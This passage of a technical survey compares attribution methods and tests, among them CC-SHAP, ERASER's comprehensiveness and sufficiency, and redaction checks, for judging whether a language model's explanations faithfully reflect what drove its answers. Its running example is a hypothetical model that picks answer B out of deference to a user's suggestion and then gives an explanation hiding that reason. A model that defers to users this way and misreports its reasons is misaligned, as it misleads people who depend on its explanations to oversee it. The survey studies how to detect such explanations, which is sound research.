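Attention weights take even less computation to obtain, because a tester can read them from a single run. They set how much information each position in a language model takes from the others. One method, attention rollout, multiplies the weights across layers to trace how information from a token spreads. But attention weights don't measure how that information changed the output. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which very different attention weights produced nearly the same predictions, so attention alone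 is weak evidence of influence.

### Why the scores differ

None of the methods has made an error on the two-cue example. Each score describes a different comparison, so it supports a different conclusion.

| Method | Score of each cue | What a tester may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | Deleting this cue alone would not change B's lead. |
| LIME | 0 to 1 | This is the cue's coefficient in the linear formula that best fits the weighted prompts. |
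| Shapley values | 1 | Averaged over both orders of adding the cues, this cue adds 1 to B's lead. |
| Gradient, gradient times input | 0 | Weakening this cue very slightly would not change B's lead. |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | If both cues strengthen evenly from absent to present, this one accounts for 1 of the 2 points gained. |

The remark would have been enough to produce answer B without the tag, so a leave-one-out score of 0 doesn't show that the remark had no influence. In this example, adding or deleting one cue always changes B's lead by either 0 or 2, so a Shapley value of 1 doesn't mean that deleting the remark would lower the lead by 1.

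A tester has to work out which claim an explanation makes before choosing a method to check it. Suppose the model explains, "I would have answered differently if you hadn't suggested B." Leave-one-out contradicts this, because the tag still leads the model to B when the remark is removed. But if the model explains, "Your suggestion was enough to make me choose B," its answer to the prompt that contains only the remark supports the explanation.

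The table below shows what each method can detect when the two cues combine in different ways. B's lead is always −1 without the cues and 1 with both.

| How the cues combine | B's lead | Leave-one-out or gradient | Shapley values or integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | $-1 + 2(a+b-ab)$ | 0 each | 1 each |
| They add up | $-1 + a + b$ | 1 each | 1 each |
| Both are needed | $-1 + 2ab$ | 2 each | 1 each |

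Shapley values and integrated gradients are the same in all three rows, so they can't show whether a cue was dispensable. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes this point with two AI models that always give identical responses, where each gets half the credit although either could replace the other. Leave-one-out scores differ across the three rows, but they add up to the actual change of 2 only in the middle row.

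All the methods in the table agree in that row because the formula for B's lead is linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove a more general version in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. They consider methods that satisfy completeness, give 0 to irrelevant parts and treat sums of functions consistently. On a smooth model, the scores from any such method equal the gradient multiplied by the input's difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model also change the scores only slightly, the model's curvature limits the remainder. Large disagreements among these methods are therefore a sign that the model is far from linear, provided that the methods share a baseline.

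A tester can also measure the overlap between the cues directly:

$$L(1,1) - L(1,0) - L(0,1) + L(0,0) = -2$$

Each cue alone adds 2 to B's lead, but together they add 2 instead of 4. This shortfall is called an interaction. Finding interactions in a real prompt is difficult because the number of possible groups doubles with every added part. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that one earlier framework could handle only about 20 parts, while a method called SPEX can handle about 1,000. SPEX can do this because very few of the possible interactions matter. *SPEX* (2025) describes a test on an input of 128 sentences, three of which people had marked as belonging together. The method ranked those three as the most important group of three sentences.

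### Choosing the target, the baseline and the units

The tester has to choose which number to explain, whatever the attribution method. A raw logit is a poor choice because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that GPT-2's logit for the target token is often around −100. LRP scores would have to add up to −100, and most of that would reflect an arbitrary offset. The paper subtracts the average logit over the whole vocabulary from the target's logit, or uses the difference between two logits when there is a clear rival token.

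The log-probability of B and B's lead over C can also give different results. Suppose a sentence in the question rules out answer A, and B and C gain equally from this. The sentence raises the log-probability of B but has no effect on B's lead over C. The log-probability is the better target for explaining why the model found B likely, while the lead is better for explaining why it chose B over C. The lead is also simple to compute, since the softmax denominators cancel:

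$$\log p(B) - \log p(C) = z_B - z_C$$

Measuring a lead also avoids one source of saturation. When an answer's probability is already close to 100%, it can hardly rise further, even if a cue greatly increases the answer's logit.

A suitable rival can be hard to find for open-ended text. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes by open models. They explained the lead of the first wrong token over an alternative that would have put the model back on a correct path. They required a lead of more than 1, partly because differences in numerical precision can shift it by about 0.5. Only 17% to 41% of the mistakes, depending on the benchmark, had a usable pair. Multiple-choice questions are easier because the rival answers are already listed.

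A remark in the input may make a model less certain without changing its preferred answer, so some questions require measuring influence on something other than that answer. The gradient methods in *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) can measure influence on a single logit, the whole probability distribution or the model's uncertainty.

The tester next chooses a baseline input, which defines what it means for a part to be absent. They can delete the user's remark, replace its tokens with neutral ones or change it to "I think the answer is C". Deleting the remark measures the effect of including it, while changing the letter measures the effect of suggesting B instead of C. Changing the letter probably gives a higher score because the new remark pushes the model towards C. Removing text can also create a prompt unlike anything in the model's training data, so some of the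 measured effect may come from how unusual the prompt is.

The choice of baseline can change an attribution completely. In the two-cue example, integrated gradients give the remark a score of 1 when the baseline has neither cue. If the baseline contains the tag but not the remark, the remark scores 0, because B already leads by 1 in that baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison in which switching between an all-zero baseline and an average baseline reversed the sign of the scores for most parts of an input. They argue that this is correct behaviour, since the two baselines define different comparisons, but that researchers must report which one they used.

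Finally, the tester has to choose which units of the input to score. Scores for individual tokens are detailed but can be hard to interpret. For example, deleting "think" from the user's remark may have no effect, and deleting "B" leaves an incomplete sentence. Explanations usually refer to whole statements, such as "you suggested B", so a score for the whole remark is easier to compare with them.

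*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* presents MExGen, a system that first scores large units such as paragraphs or sentences, then divides only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. This saves many runs on long inputs, but it can miss redundant cues. If the user's remark and the metadata tag are in different paragraphs and the system uses leave-one-out, both paragraphs may score 0, and the system will then divide neither.

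### Long outputs and text-only access

For an output longer than one token, testers usually keep the model's response fixed and measure how probable it is under each altered prompt. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the chosen part of the output:

$$F(x; y) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. MExGen divides the sum by the number of tokens to put long and short outputs on the same scale.

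Keeping the response fixed can hide influence that passes through a chain of thought. Suppose a model writes, "The user suggests B, and that seems right," and then answers B. If the tester removes the user's remark but keeps this reasoning, the reasoning still contains the suggestion. The probability of B may barely fall, even though the remark led to the reasoning.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this by measuring how much each generated piece of text depends on the prompt and on the text generated before it. They then combine the influence along every path from the prompt to the answer. For example, suppose the remark has a direct influence of 0.1 on the answer and an influence of 0.5 on a reasoning sentence, which in turn has an influence of 0.8 on the answer. The remark's total influence is

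$$0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.5$$

Counting only the direct influence would understate the total influence by a factor of five. Walker and Ewetz report that their approach improved faithfulness test scores by up to 40% on average.

Another solution is to explain the whole response, including the reasoning. Removing the remark would then lower the probability of the sentence that mentions the user, and this drop would count towards the remark's score.

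When a service returns only text, MExGen scores each response to an altered input by its similarity to the original response. An example in the MExGen paper uses the question "Where was Beyoncé born?" and a short biography that says she was "born and raised in Houston". Without that sentence, the model answers "Not in the context", which scores 0.01. When the sentence is shortened to "Born in Houston", the model answers that she was born in Houston. This scores 0.4, although it answers the question as well as the original response did. The attribution therefore reflects changes in wording as well as in the answer.

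The MExGen paper compares six ways to turn an output into a number. On a summarisation task, rankings of input parts based on text similarity had correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 with the ranking based on log-probabilities. The paper recommends log-probabilities where a service provides them. For a multiple-choice question, a tester with text-only access can instead use the share of sampled answers that choose a given option, such as B.

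### What the methods cost

The methods require very different numbers of model runs. A forward run computes an output from an input, and a backward run computes gradients. The table gives the number of runs for a prompt with $N$ parts.

| Method | Runs | For 20 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 forward | 1 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 of each |
| Integrated gradients with $K$ steps | $K$ forward, $K$ backward | 50 of each if $K = 50$ |
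| Leave-one-out | $N + 1$ forward | 21 |
| MExGen's version of LIME | $5N$ to $10N$ forward | 100 to 200 |
| Shapley values from $M$ random orders | about $MN$ forward | about 2,000 if $M = 100$ |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^N$ forward | 1,048,576 |

Standard LIME uses thousands of runs regardless of the number of parts, while MExGen limits the runs to a small multiple of that number. MExGen also limits how many parts it removes at once, which keeps the altered prompts close to the original. If it removed only one part at a time, it would give both cues in the example a score of 0, just as leave-one-out does.

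Running the model more times doesn't necessarily identify the important parts much better. The MExGen paper compares attribution methods by removing the parts each one ranked highest and measuring how much the output changes. Its versions of LIME and Shapley values usually did best, but leave-one-out, which needs fewer runs, came close. For one summarisation model, the scores were 13.6 for LIME, 13.8 for Shapley values and 13.1 for leave-one-out. The extra runs matter most when parts of the prompt overlap or depend on one another.

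Liu, Kandpal and Raffel made leave-one-out much faster on models with about 70 billion parameters. The altered prompts share their beginnings, so the system can reuse earlier results and avoid about half the computation. It can also score whole paragraphs first and examine only the highest-scoring ones, or use a smaller model from the same family in place of the original. Combinations of these shortcuts were up to 300 times faster than ordinary leave-one-out. Scoring the sources could then take a thirtieth of the time needed to write the response.

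Using a smaller stand-in model to test faithfulness is risky because it may respond differently to a user's remark than the model under test. A safer method uses the stand-in only to discard text that seems unimportant, then scores the rest with the model under test. In one experiment, half of the text was discarded this way, and the remaining half contained 90% of the important sources.

Other systems reduce the number of runs by searching. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) combines existing methods such as Shapley values with a guided search for the passages in a long context that contributed most to an output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* trains a small network on a model's past prompts and responses to predict which prompt sentences influenced a given output sentence. Once the network is trained, the method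 needs no new runs of the model. The paper describes its results as observational, not causal. The network could learn that responses often match users' suggestions, but this would not establish that a particular suggestion changed an answer.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can now attribute outputs on much longer prompts. Tan and colleagues applied a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a 4-billion-parameter model, using records of AI agents that averaged over 12,000 tokens. The scores gave useful clues about some of the agents' mistakes but not others. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) introduces FlashTrace, which handles long outputs by tracing influence back through the model's reasoning. The paper reports that FlashTrace was more than 130 times faster than earlier methods.

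Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, compute scores for a whole response from two forward runs and one backward run. One forward run uses the original prompt, and the other replaces the parts under study with the token that marks the end of a text. Ordinary gradients use the slope of each operation at the original input. DeltaTrace uses the average slope between the two runs:

$$\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta u} = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{u_1 - u_0}$$

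Here $u$ is the input to an operation, $h$ is its output, and the subscripts 1 and 0 refer to the original and altered prompts. When an operation multiplies two changing quantities, the method divides their joint effect equally between them. In the two-cue example, each cue gets half of the change in $ab$, so each scores $2(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) = 1$. This matches the Shapley value, whereas an ordinary gradient gives 0.

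Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on the open model Qwen3-8B. In some tasks, the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments through a long text. The parts DeltaTrace ranked highest contained 88% of the relevant text, compared with 77% for FlashTrace and 30% for a method that removed parts of the input. This comparison assumes that the model used the text the task required. In a separate timing test, DeltaTrace took about 0.7 seconds per example. Like the gradient methods, it needs white-box access.

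## Do the answer and its explanation draw on the same parts of the input?

Attribution methods can score how much each part of a prompt influenced any text a model writes, including its explanation. A tester can compute attributions for the answer and the explanation separately and compare them. Suppose the user's remark "I think the answer is B" strongly influenced the answer but barely influenced the explanation. The model must have written the explanation mostly from other information, which is a reason to doubt that it describes how the model chose B.

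### Early comparisons

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested versions of T5, a small language model, that they had trained to write an answer and then an explanation. They worried that the model could learn the two tasks separately and write explanations that imitated human ones without using any of the computation behind the answer.

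Their first test added random noise to the numbers that represent the input. Asked what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" at low noise and gave a sensible explanation. At higher noise, both turned into fragments and repetition. On all three datasets, answers and explanations got worse at similar noise levels. This is weak evidence of a link, because heavy noise would probably ruin two unrelated outputs as well.

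In a second, more specific test, Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to find the input tokens that most influenced the explanation, masked the top 10, 20 or 30% of them, and retrained the model on the masked text. Its answers became less accurate than when they masked the same number of random tokens. Masking the tokens that most influenced the answer also harmed the explanations more than random masking did. So the answer and explanation relied on some of the same tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank later objected that the tests had no clear threshold for how similarly the answer and explanation had to respond.

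Comparing the two attributions directly gives a number instead. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2023) credits an early version of this comparison to Wu and Mooney, who worked on models that answer questions about images. He reasons that a system has to reproduce the important steps that led to its answers in order to explain them reliably. An explanation isn't following those steps if it relies on information that didn't affect the answer, and it can't reliably report information that did affect the answer if it ignores that information.

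Ambsdorf gives the example of a photograph of people on a tennis court. A model correctly says they are playing tennis and explains, "They are holding tennis rackets." People found this convincing. But the attributions showed that the explanation drew only on the rackets, while the answer also drew on the people and the net, so the model might have answered "tennis" even without the rackets.

Ambsdorf also checked whether the score behaved as expected. The system had separate modules for answers and explanations, and Ambsdorf gradually removed the explanation module's other sources of information so that it had to rely on the answer module. This should have made the attributions for the answer and the explanation more similar, but it did so only for text, and only on one of the two datasets.

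### How CC-SHAP works

Parcalabescu and Frank developed CC-SHAP, which uses Shapley values to make the comparison. It works on any model that writes text one token at a time, and it handles both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought. The calculation has four steps, shown here with invented numbers. The example prompt has three parts: the question, the user's remark and the answer options. The answer is the single token "B", and to keep the arithmetic short, the explanation has only two tokens.

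First, the tester computes a Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ for the influence of each input part $j$ on the probability of each output token $t$. Second, the tester divides each value by the sum of the absolute values for that output token:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}$$

| Output token | | Question | Remark | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Shapley values | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
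| | After division by 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Explanation, first token | Shapley values | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | After division by 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Explanation, second token | Shapley values | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0 |
| | After division by 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

Third, the tester averages these ratios over the $T$ tokens of each output:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{T} \sum_t r_j^t$$

This gives $c^A = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$ for the answer and $c^E = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ for the explanation. The last step is to compute the cosine similarity of the two lists:

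$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{c^A \cdot c^E}{\lVert c^A \rVert \, \lVert c^E \rVert} = \frac{0.24}{0.735 \times 0.812} \approx 0.40$$

A score of 1 means that the answer and the explanation drew on the parts of the input in the same proportions. A score of −1 means that the proportions were the same but the effects were opposite, so each part that made one more likely made the other less likely. In the example, the score is fairly low because the answer depended mainly on the remark and the explanation depended mainly on the question.

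The second step puts all output tokens on the same scale, but also gives them equal weight. In the table, the input barely affects the explanation's second token, perhaps because the first token already makes it predictable, yet the second token counts as much as the first. Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for rare tokens that the input hardly influenced, since enough of these could distort the average.

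In practice, they scored individual tokens instead of three large parts. Computing exact Shapley values would have taken too long, so they sampled $2p + 1$ combinations for a prompt of $p$ tokens, or 201 for 100 tokens. They consider it an advantage that CC-SHAP needs no specially edited prompts. But it still needs masked prompts, and Herrewijnen and colleagues list it among the perturbation-based tests whose assumptions they reject.

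### Comparing the tests on the same models

Before this work, each research group had used different models and data, so nobody could tell whether their tests agreed. Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and seven existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The models were base and chat versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, plus GPT-2. The tests disagreed considerably. That result is still useful, but the scores are a poor guide to current models because all the models tested are now old.

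The table gives results for one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each percentage is the share of examples that a test counted as faithful. The four tests in the middle rows alter a chain of thought and check whether the answer changes.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Suggested answer | 1% | 38% | 100% |
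| Reasoning cut short | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Reasoning replaced by dots | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Mistake added to reasoning | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Reasoning reworded | 47% | 71% | 100% |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc explanation | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Llama 2 7B's results range from 1% to 65%. Some of this spread is reasonable, because the inserted-words test examined post-hoc explanations and the suggested-answer test examined chains of thought. But its results on chains of thought alone still range from 1% to 58%. The model also answered only 23% of the questions correctly when it gave its answer first, compared with 33% for guessing.

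A test can give a score without measuring anything about the explanation, as happened with GPT-2. Its answers stayed the same after nearly all the changes to its reasoning, so it scored 0% on a test that requires the answer to change and 100% on one that requires it to stay the same. CC-SHAP doesn't require the answer to change, so its scores still varied from example to example.

CC-SHAP agreed most with the inserted-words test, but only weakly. Across the 55 combinations of model and task, their correlation was at least 0.1 in 23 and −0.1 or lower in five. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral usually had higher CC-SHAP scores than their base versions, while Falcon showed no clear pattern. Larger models didn't score consistently higher.

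The average CC-SHAP scores all lay between −0.37 and 0.35. Taken at face value, these scores mean that even the best models' explanations drew on the input very differently from their answers. But errors in the estimated Shapley values could also have lowered the scores, since random errors make two similar lists of values look less alike. Repeating the tests on one task gave almost the same averages, but an average can be stable even if the individual scores are noisy.

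The attributions can also help a tester interpret another test's result. Parcalabescu and Frank inserted the word "outside" into a question about reading and computed the attributions before and after. For four of the five models, the influences on the answer hardly changed, while those on the explanation changed markedly. A tester who only checked whether the explanation contained "outside" would have missed this difference.

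### Later versions

CC-SHAP took about four minutes per example, while the suggested-answer test needs only two runs of the model. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), which compares how well several tests separate faithful from unfaithful explanations, left CC-SHAP out of its scaling experiments because it was too slow. Researchers have still used CC-SHAP in new settings, including phishing detection (*Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, 2025) and compressed models (*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, 2026).

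Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used faster attribution methods to build a much larger collection of scored explanations, the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank. They found that comparing the rankings of input tokens distinguished good explanations from bad ones more clearly than cosine similarity did.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, replaced Shapley values with activation patching. They ran a model on a prompt, then on a version with a few words replaced so that the correct answer changed. During the second run, they copied in the activations from one token and layer of the first run and measured how far the original output's probability recovered. They repeated this for each token and layer to get one grid of influences for the answer and another for the explanation, then compared the grids by cosine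 similarity. The answer and explanation can therefore have low similarity even when they rely on the same words, if the information passes through different layers.

They argue that Shapley values are unreliable here because masking creates prompts unlike those the model was trained on. In one experiment, they changed a statement from illogical to sensible and checked whether each method attributed more influence to the changed words than to the rest. Shapley values did so for only 12% of the sensible statements, compared with nearly 95% for activation patching. However, the comparison favours activation patching, because that method starts by replacing exactly those words and then measures what restores the original output.

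Yeo and colleagues also ran CC-SHAP on six Gemma 2 models and got average scores from 0.15 to 0.98, far above those in the original study. The smallest chat model scored 0.98 when it had to confirm that a statement defies common sense. In the original study, models saw two statements from the same dataset and chose the one that defies common sense, and none scored above 0.12 with post-hoc explanations. The studies used different models and task formats, so their scores are hard to compare.

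### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that all these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency. Most compare only outputs, so they can't establish what process produced the answer. A model might produce answers and explanations through separate internal mechanisms that happen to agree, or it might use the same mechanism for both and still contradict itself.

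They also treat a pass on any edit-based test as provisional, because further testing might show that the explanation is unfaithful.

CC-SHAP uses more than the text of the outputs, but it measures only how much each part of the input mattered. Ambsdorf gives a simple example of why this isn't enough. Two programs each receive a pair of numbers. One outputs the second number, and the other outputs 1 if the second number isn't zero and −1 if it is. Only the second number influences the output of either program, yet they compute different things. Similarly, the remark could influence an answer because the model deferred to the user, but influence the explanation only because the model repeated the letter B.

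Wiegreffe and colleagues present their two tests as a sanity check. If every faithful explanation must pass a test, a developer could use it to reject explanations that fail, even though passing proves little.

This defence works only if the condition is necessary. That is easy to accept for plain contradictions. If a model says that it ignored the user's remark, but its answer changes whenever the remark changes, the statement is false. Parcalabescu and Frank make a stronger claim for CC-SHAP, that input tokens must contribute similarly to the answer and to any faithful explanation of it. Nobody can check this claim directly without a set of explanations known to be faithful, and no such set exists. In November 2026, Sun still described validating faithfulness tests as an open problem.

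### An explanation that hides the remark

Suppose the model answers B because the user suggested it, then explains, "The Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders and grew maize." The remark may have steered this explanation too. Having read that the user favours B, the model looked for something to say in support of B. If the user had suggested C, the model would have written an argument for C. The attribution for the explanation might then be (0.25, 0.65, 0.10), compared with (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for the answer:

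$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.7 \times 0.65 + 0.1 \times 0.10}{0.735 \times 0.704} \approx 0.996$$

The explanation gets an almost perfect score even though it omits the main reason for the answer. The attribution is correct, because the remark did influence both outputs, but CC-SHAP compares influences without checking what the explanation says. Parcalabescu and Frank list this as one of its advantages, since the tester doesn't have to judge what counts as a mention. However, the reader of the explanation needs to know about the remark, and the score doesn't show whether the explanation mentions it.

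"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" reports that the models wrote different explanations each time the tests were repeated. The results of the other tests varied considerably, but CC-SHAP scores barely changed, because the input influences were almost equal even when the text differed. The paper describes this as robustness. It also means that the wording of an explanation can change with little effect on its score, although wording often determines whether an explanation is true.

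Averaging over many examples wouldn't solve the problem. Ambsdorf accepts that similar attributions don't prove faithfulness in a single case, but conjectures that they do if the similarity holds across a large set of difficult tasks, because a counterexample is hard to imagine. A model that always argues for the user's suggestion would be a counterexample. On every question, the suggestion would influence both the answer and the explanation, but the explanation wouldn't need to mention it.

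Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, also object that comparing attributions ignores the meaning of what the model represents internally. They instead look for the explanation's content in the model's activations. If a model says that the director of the film *Persona* came from Sweden, and explains that the director was Ingmar Bergman, they check whether "Ingmar Bergman" can be read from its activations while it processes the question. For Gemma 2 27B, the largest model they tested, 69% of the explanations of correct answers and 60% of those of wrong answers passed this check.

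This method can expose a reason that the model made up afterwards, which CC-SHAP might miss. It is less useful for detecting omissions. The score is the share of the explanation's concepts that the method finds inside the model, so an explanation that names maize and leaves out the user can still get a perfect score. Finding a concept in the activations also doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the answer.

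### Does a faithful explanation need the same proportions?

A faithful explanation may also get a low score. Suppose a model writes, "You suggested B, so I chose it," and the attribution for this sentence is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Its score is 0.99. The model then adds some true background about the Hohokam, four times as long as the first sentence, with an attribution of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Because CC-SHAP averages over tokens, the attribution for the whole explanation is

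$$0.2 \times (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) + 0.8 \times (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) = (0.66, 0.24, 0.10)$$

and the score falls to 0.59. The explanation still tells the user why the model chose B, yet it scores far below the one that hid the remark. Describing a cause can take very few words, however strong the cause was. Other parts of the input may need more words because they are complicated or unfamiliar to the reader.

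The kind of output can also affect which parts of the input a model uses. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) applied CC-SHAP to four models that take both images and text. Most were less self-consistent than text-only models, and images contributed significantly more to explanations than to answers. This difference doesn't establish that the explanations were unfaithful. A faithful explanation might also draw more on the image, because it often has to describe what is in the picture, while a one-word answer needs little of that detail.

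Another problem is that a model explaining its answer afterwards can draw on the answer itself. Once "B" is in the text, the model can argue for B without using the user's remark again. CC-SHAP compares only the influences of the original input, so it leaves out the answer's influence on the explanation. That influence can be large. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured what influenced each new token as a model answered 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, compared with 25% for the question. Nguyen warns against concluding from such figures that the prompt didn't matter, because the prompt also influenced those earlier tokens.

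In the running example, suppose an explanation takes 0.32 of its influence from the question, 0.04 from the remark, 0.04 from the options and 0.60 from the model's own answer. Leaving out the answer and rescaling the rest gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with the score of 0.40 calculated earlier. But the answer itself depended on the three parts in the proportions (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). A tester can trace its influence back to them, much as Walker and Ewetz do for chains of thought:

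$$(0.32, 0.04, 0.04) + 0.60 \times (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) = (0.44, 0.46, 0.10)$$

The score is now 0.89, although the model, the prompt and the explanation are the same. The lower score was calculated with the answer held fixed, so it measures what else the model used to justify that answer. The higher score includes the remark's indirect effect through the answer. A tester who reports either score has to say whether the answer was held fixed.

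## Does the explanation name the parts of the input that mattered?

CC-SHAP scores an explanation without using its content. A more direct test is to ask the model to list the words that drove its answer, or to score every word, and then measure whether those words had any influence. A list is easier to check than prose because each item is already part of the prompt.

### Removing the named words

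DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for testing explanations, defined two measures that later studies adopted. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability of the model's answer $y$ given the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the named words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

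High comprehensiveness means that the answer depended on the named words. A negative value means that the model's confidence in the answer rose without them. For sufficiency, a low score is better, despite the name, because a value near 0 means that the named words alone support the answer almost as well as the full input.

Suppose the model in the running example gives B a probability of 0.90 (the numbers here are invented). The tester checks three possible lists and keeps the answer options in every version of the prompt.

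| The model names | B without the named words | B with only the named words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's remark | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "Maize" | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| The whole question and the remark | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

The remark does well on both measures and "maize" does badly on both. But a list that names the whole input scores best, and it is useless to a reader, so comparisons are fair only between lists of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues either cut each ranking of words to the average length that human annotators had marked or averaged the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

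The two measures can also disagree. Suppose the prompt contains both the remark and a metadata tag, and either is enough to produce B. A list that names only the remark has a comprehensiveness of 0, because removing the remark doesn't change the output, and a sufficiency of 0, because the remark alone still produces B.

DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings for comparison. For one classifier of film reviews, LIME's rankings scored 0.19 on comprehensiveness and 0.09 on sufficiency, while random rankings scored 0.06 and 0.33.

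But a high score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised LIME's comprehensiveness score on one dataset from 0.16 to 0.66 while the model's accuracy on the task stayed the same. It did this by detecting inputs with missing words and changing the output only for those.

### Scores that a model gives its own words

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, ran an early version of the test on ChatGPT. They gave it 100 sentences from film reviews and asked it to classify each as positive or negative and to score every word from −1 to 1. They had no access to its probabilities, so they used the confidence it stated as a number when told to. They then compared ChatGPT's word scores with those from LIME and from leave-one-out, which they call occlusion.

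| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.23 |

These results are for the version in which ChatGPT classified the sentence before scoring its words. This version did about as well as LIME, which needed an average of 183 altered versions of a sentence to explain it. Asking ChatGPT for a short list of the most important words, without scores, did not clearly improve the results. Yet the methods differed greatly in which words they identified as important.

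Huang and colleagues suggest that such different rankings, oddly, did equally well because all of them may be mediocre, or because the test may have been too coarse to separate good from bad. There is good evidence that it was too coarse. ChatGPT gave "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" a confidence of 0.90, and it still gave 0.80 when little more than "One of the movies" remained. The test can't rank words against each other if deleting any one of them leaves the stated confidence unchanged, and this was true of 54.5% of words across all the sentences, or 82.6% when ChatGPT wrote its scores before classifying.

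ChatGPT's scores were coarse too. It used only about six different scores per sentence, though sentences averaged 18 words. When the researchers showed it examples with finer scores, it reused some of them, such as 0.825 for "great", which looks more like imitation than measurement. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it defined the ends of the scale as negative and positive sentiment. A model could fill in such a list by rating the tone of each word, without using any information about how it had classified the sentence.

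### Redacting the words on the list

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, did not rely on the model's stated confidence. They asked a model to classify a text, allowing "unknown" as an answer, and to list the words it needed to do so. They then replaced those words with a marker for redacted text and asked for the classification again in a new session, so that the model couldn't see its list and answer to match it. The list passed if the model could no longer classify the text.

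They also tried two other kinds of explanation. In one, the model itself redacted the text. In the other, it edited the text to change its answer, and the edit passed if the answer did change.

The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. On film reviews, edits were the most faithful explanations for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's edits worked well only on film reviews, while its word lists worked well only on two other tasks. Rewording the requests made little difference. These models are now old, so the individual results matter less than the warning that a model's success with one kind of explanation doesn't imply success with another.

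The redaction check is a yes-or-no version of comprehensiveness, and it can reject a correct list. If a tester redacts "I think the answer is B", an ordinary multiple-choice question remains. The model will probably answer A, not "unknown", so the check rejects the list even though the remark was the reason for the first answer. The check suits tasks where the listed words contain all the evidence. It can also accept a bad list, since a model that redacted the entire text would always pass, but Madsen and colleagues didn't see this happen.

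They also caution that a failed check doesn't prove that a model can't explain itself, because another prompt might have worked. For example, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B to classify food recalls by type of hazard and then to edit each notice so that its own answer would change. Only 29% of the edits succeeded. In some failures, the model picked out the right word but replaced it with another hazard of the same type, such as "salmonella" with "e. coli".

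### A guess at what mattered

In the same study, Randl and colleagues asked three small open models for the phrases that had most influenced their answers. They compared these phrases with ones that people had marked and with attributions based on gradients and attention. On the food recalls, all three models' phrases correlated with the gradient-times-input attributions. On film reviews, the phrases didn't correlate with any of the attributions.

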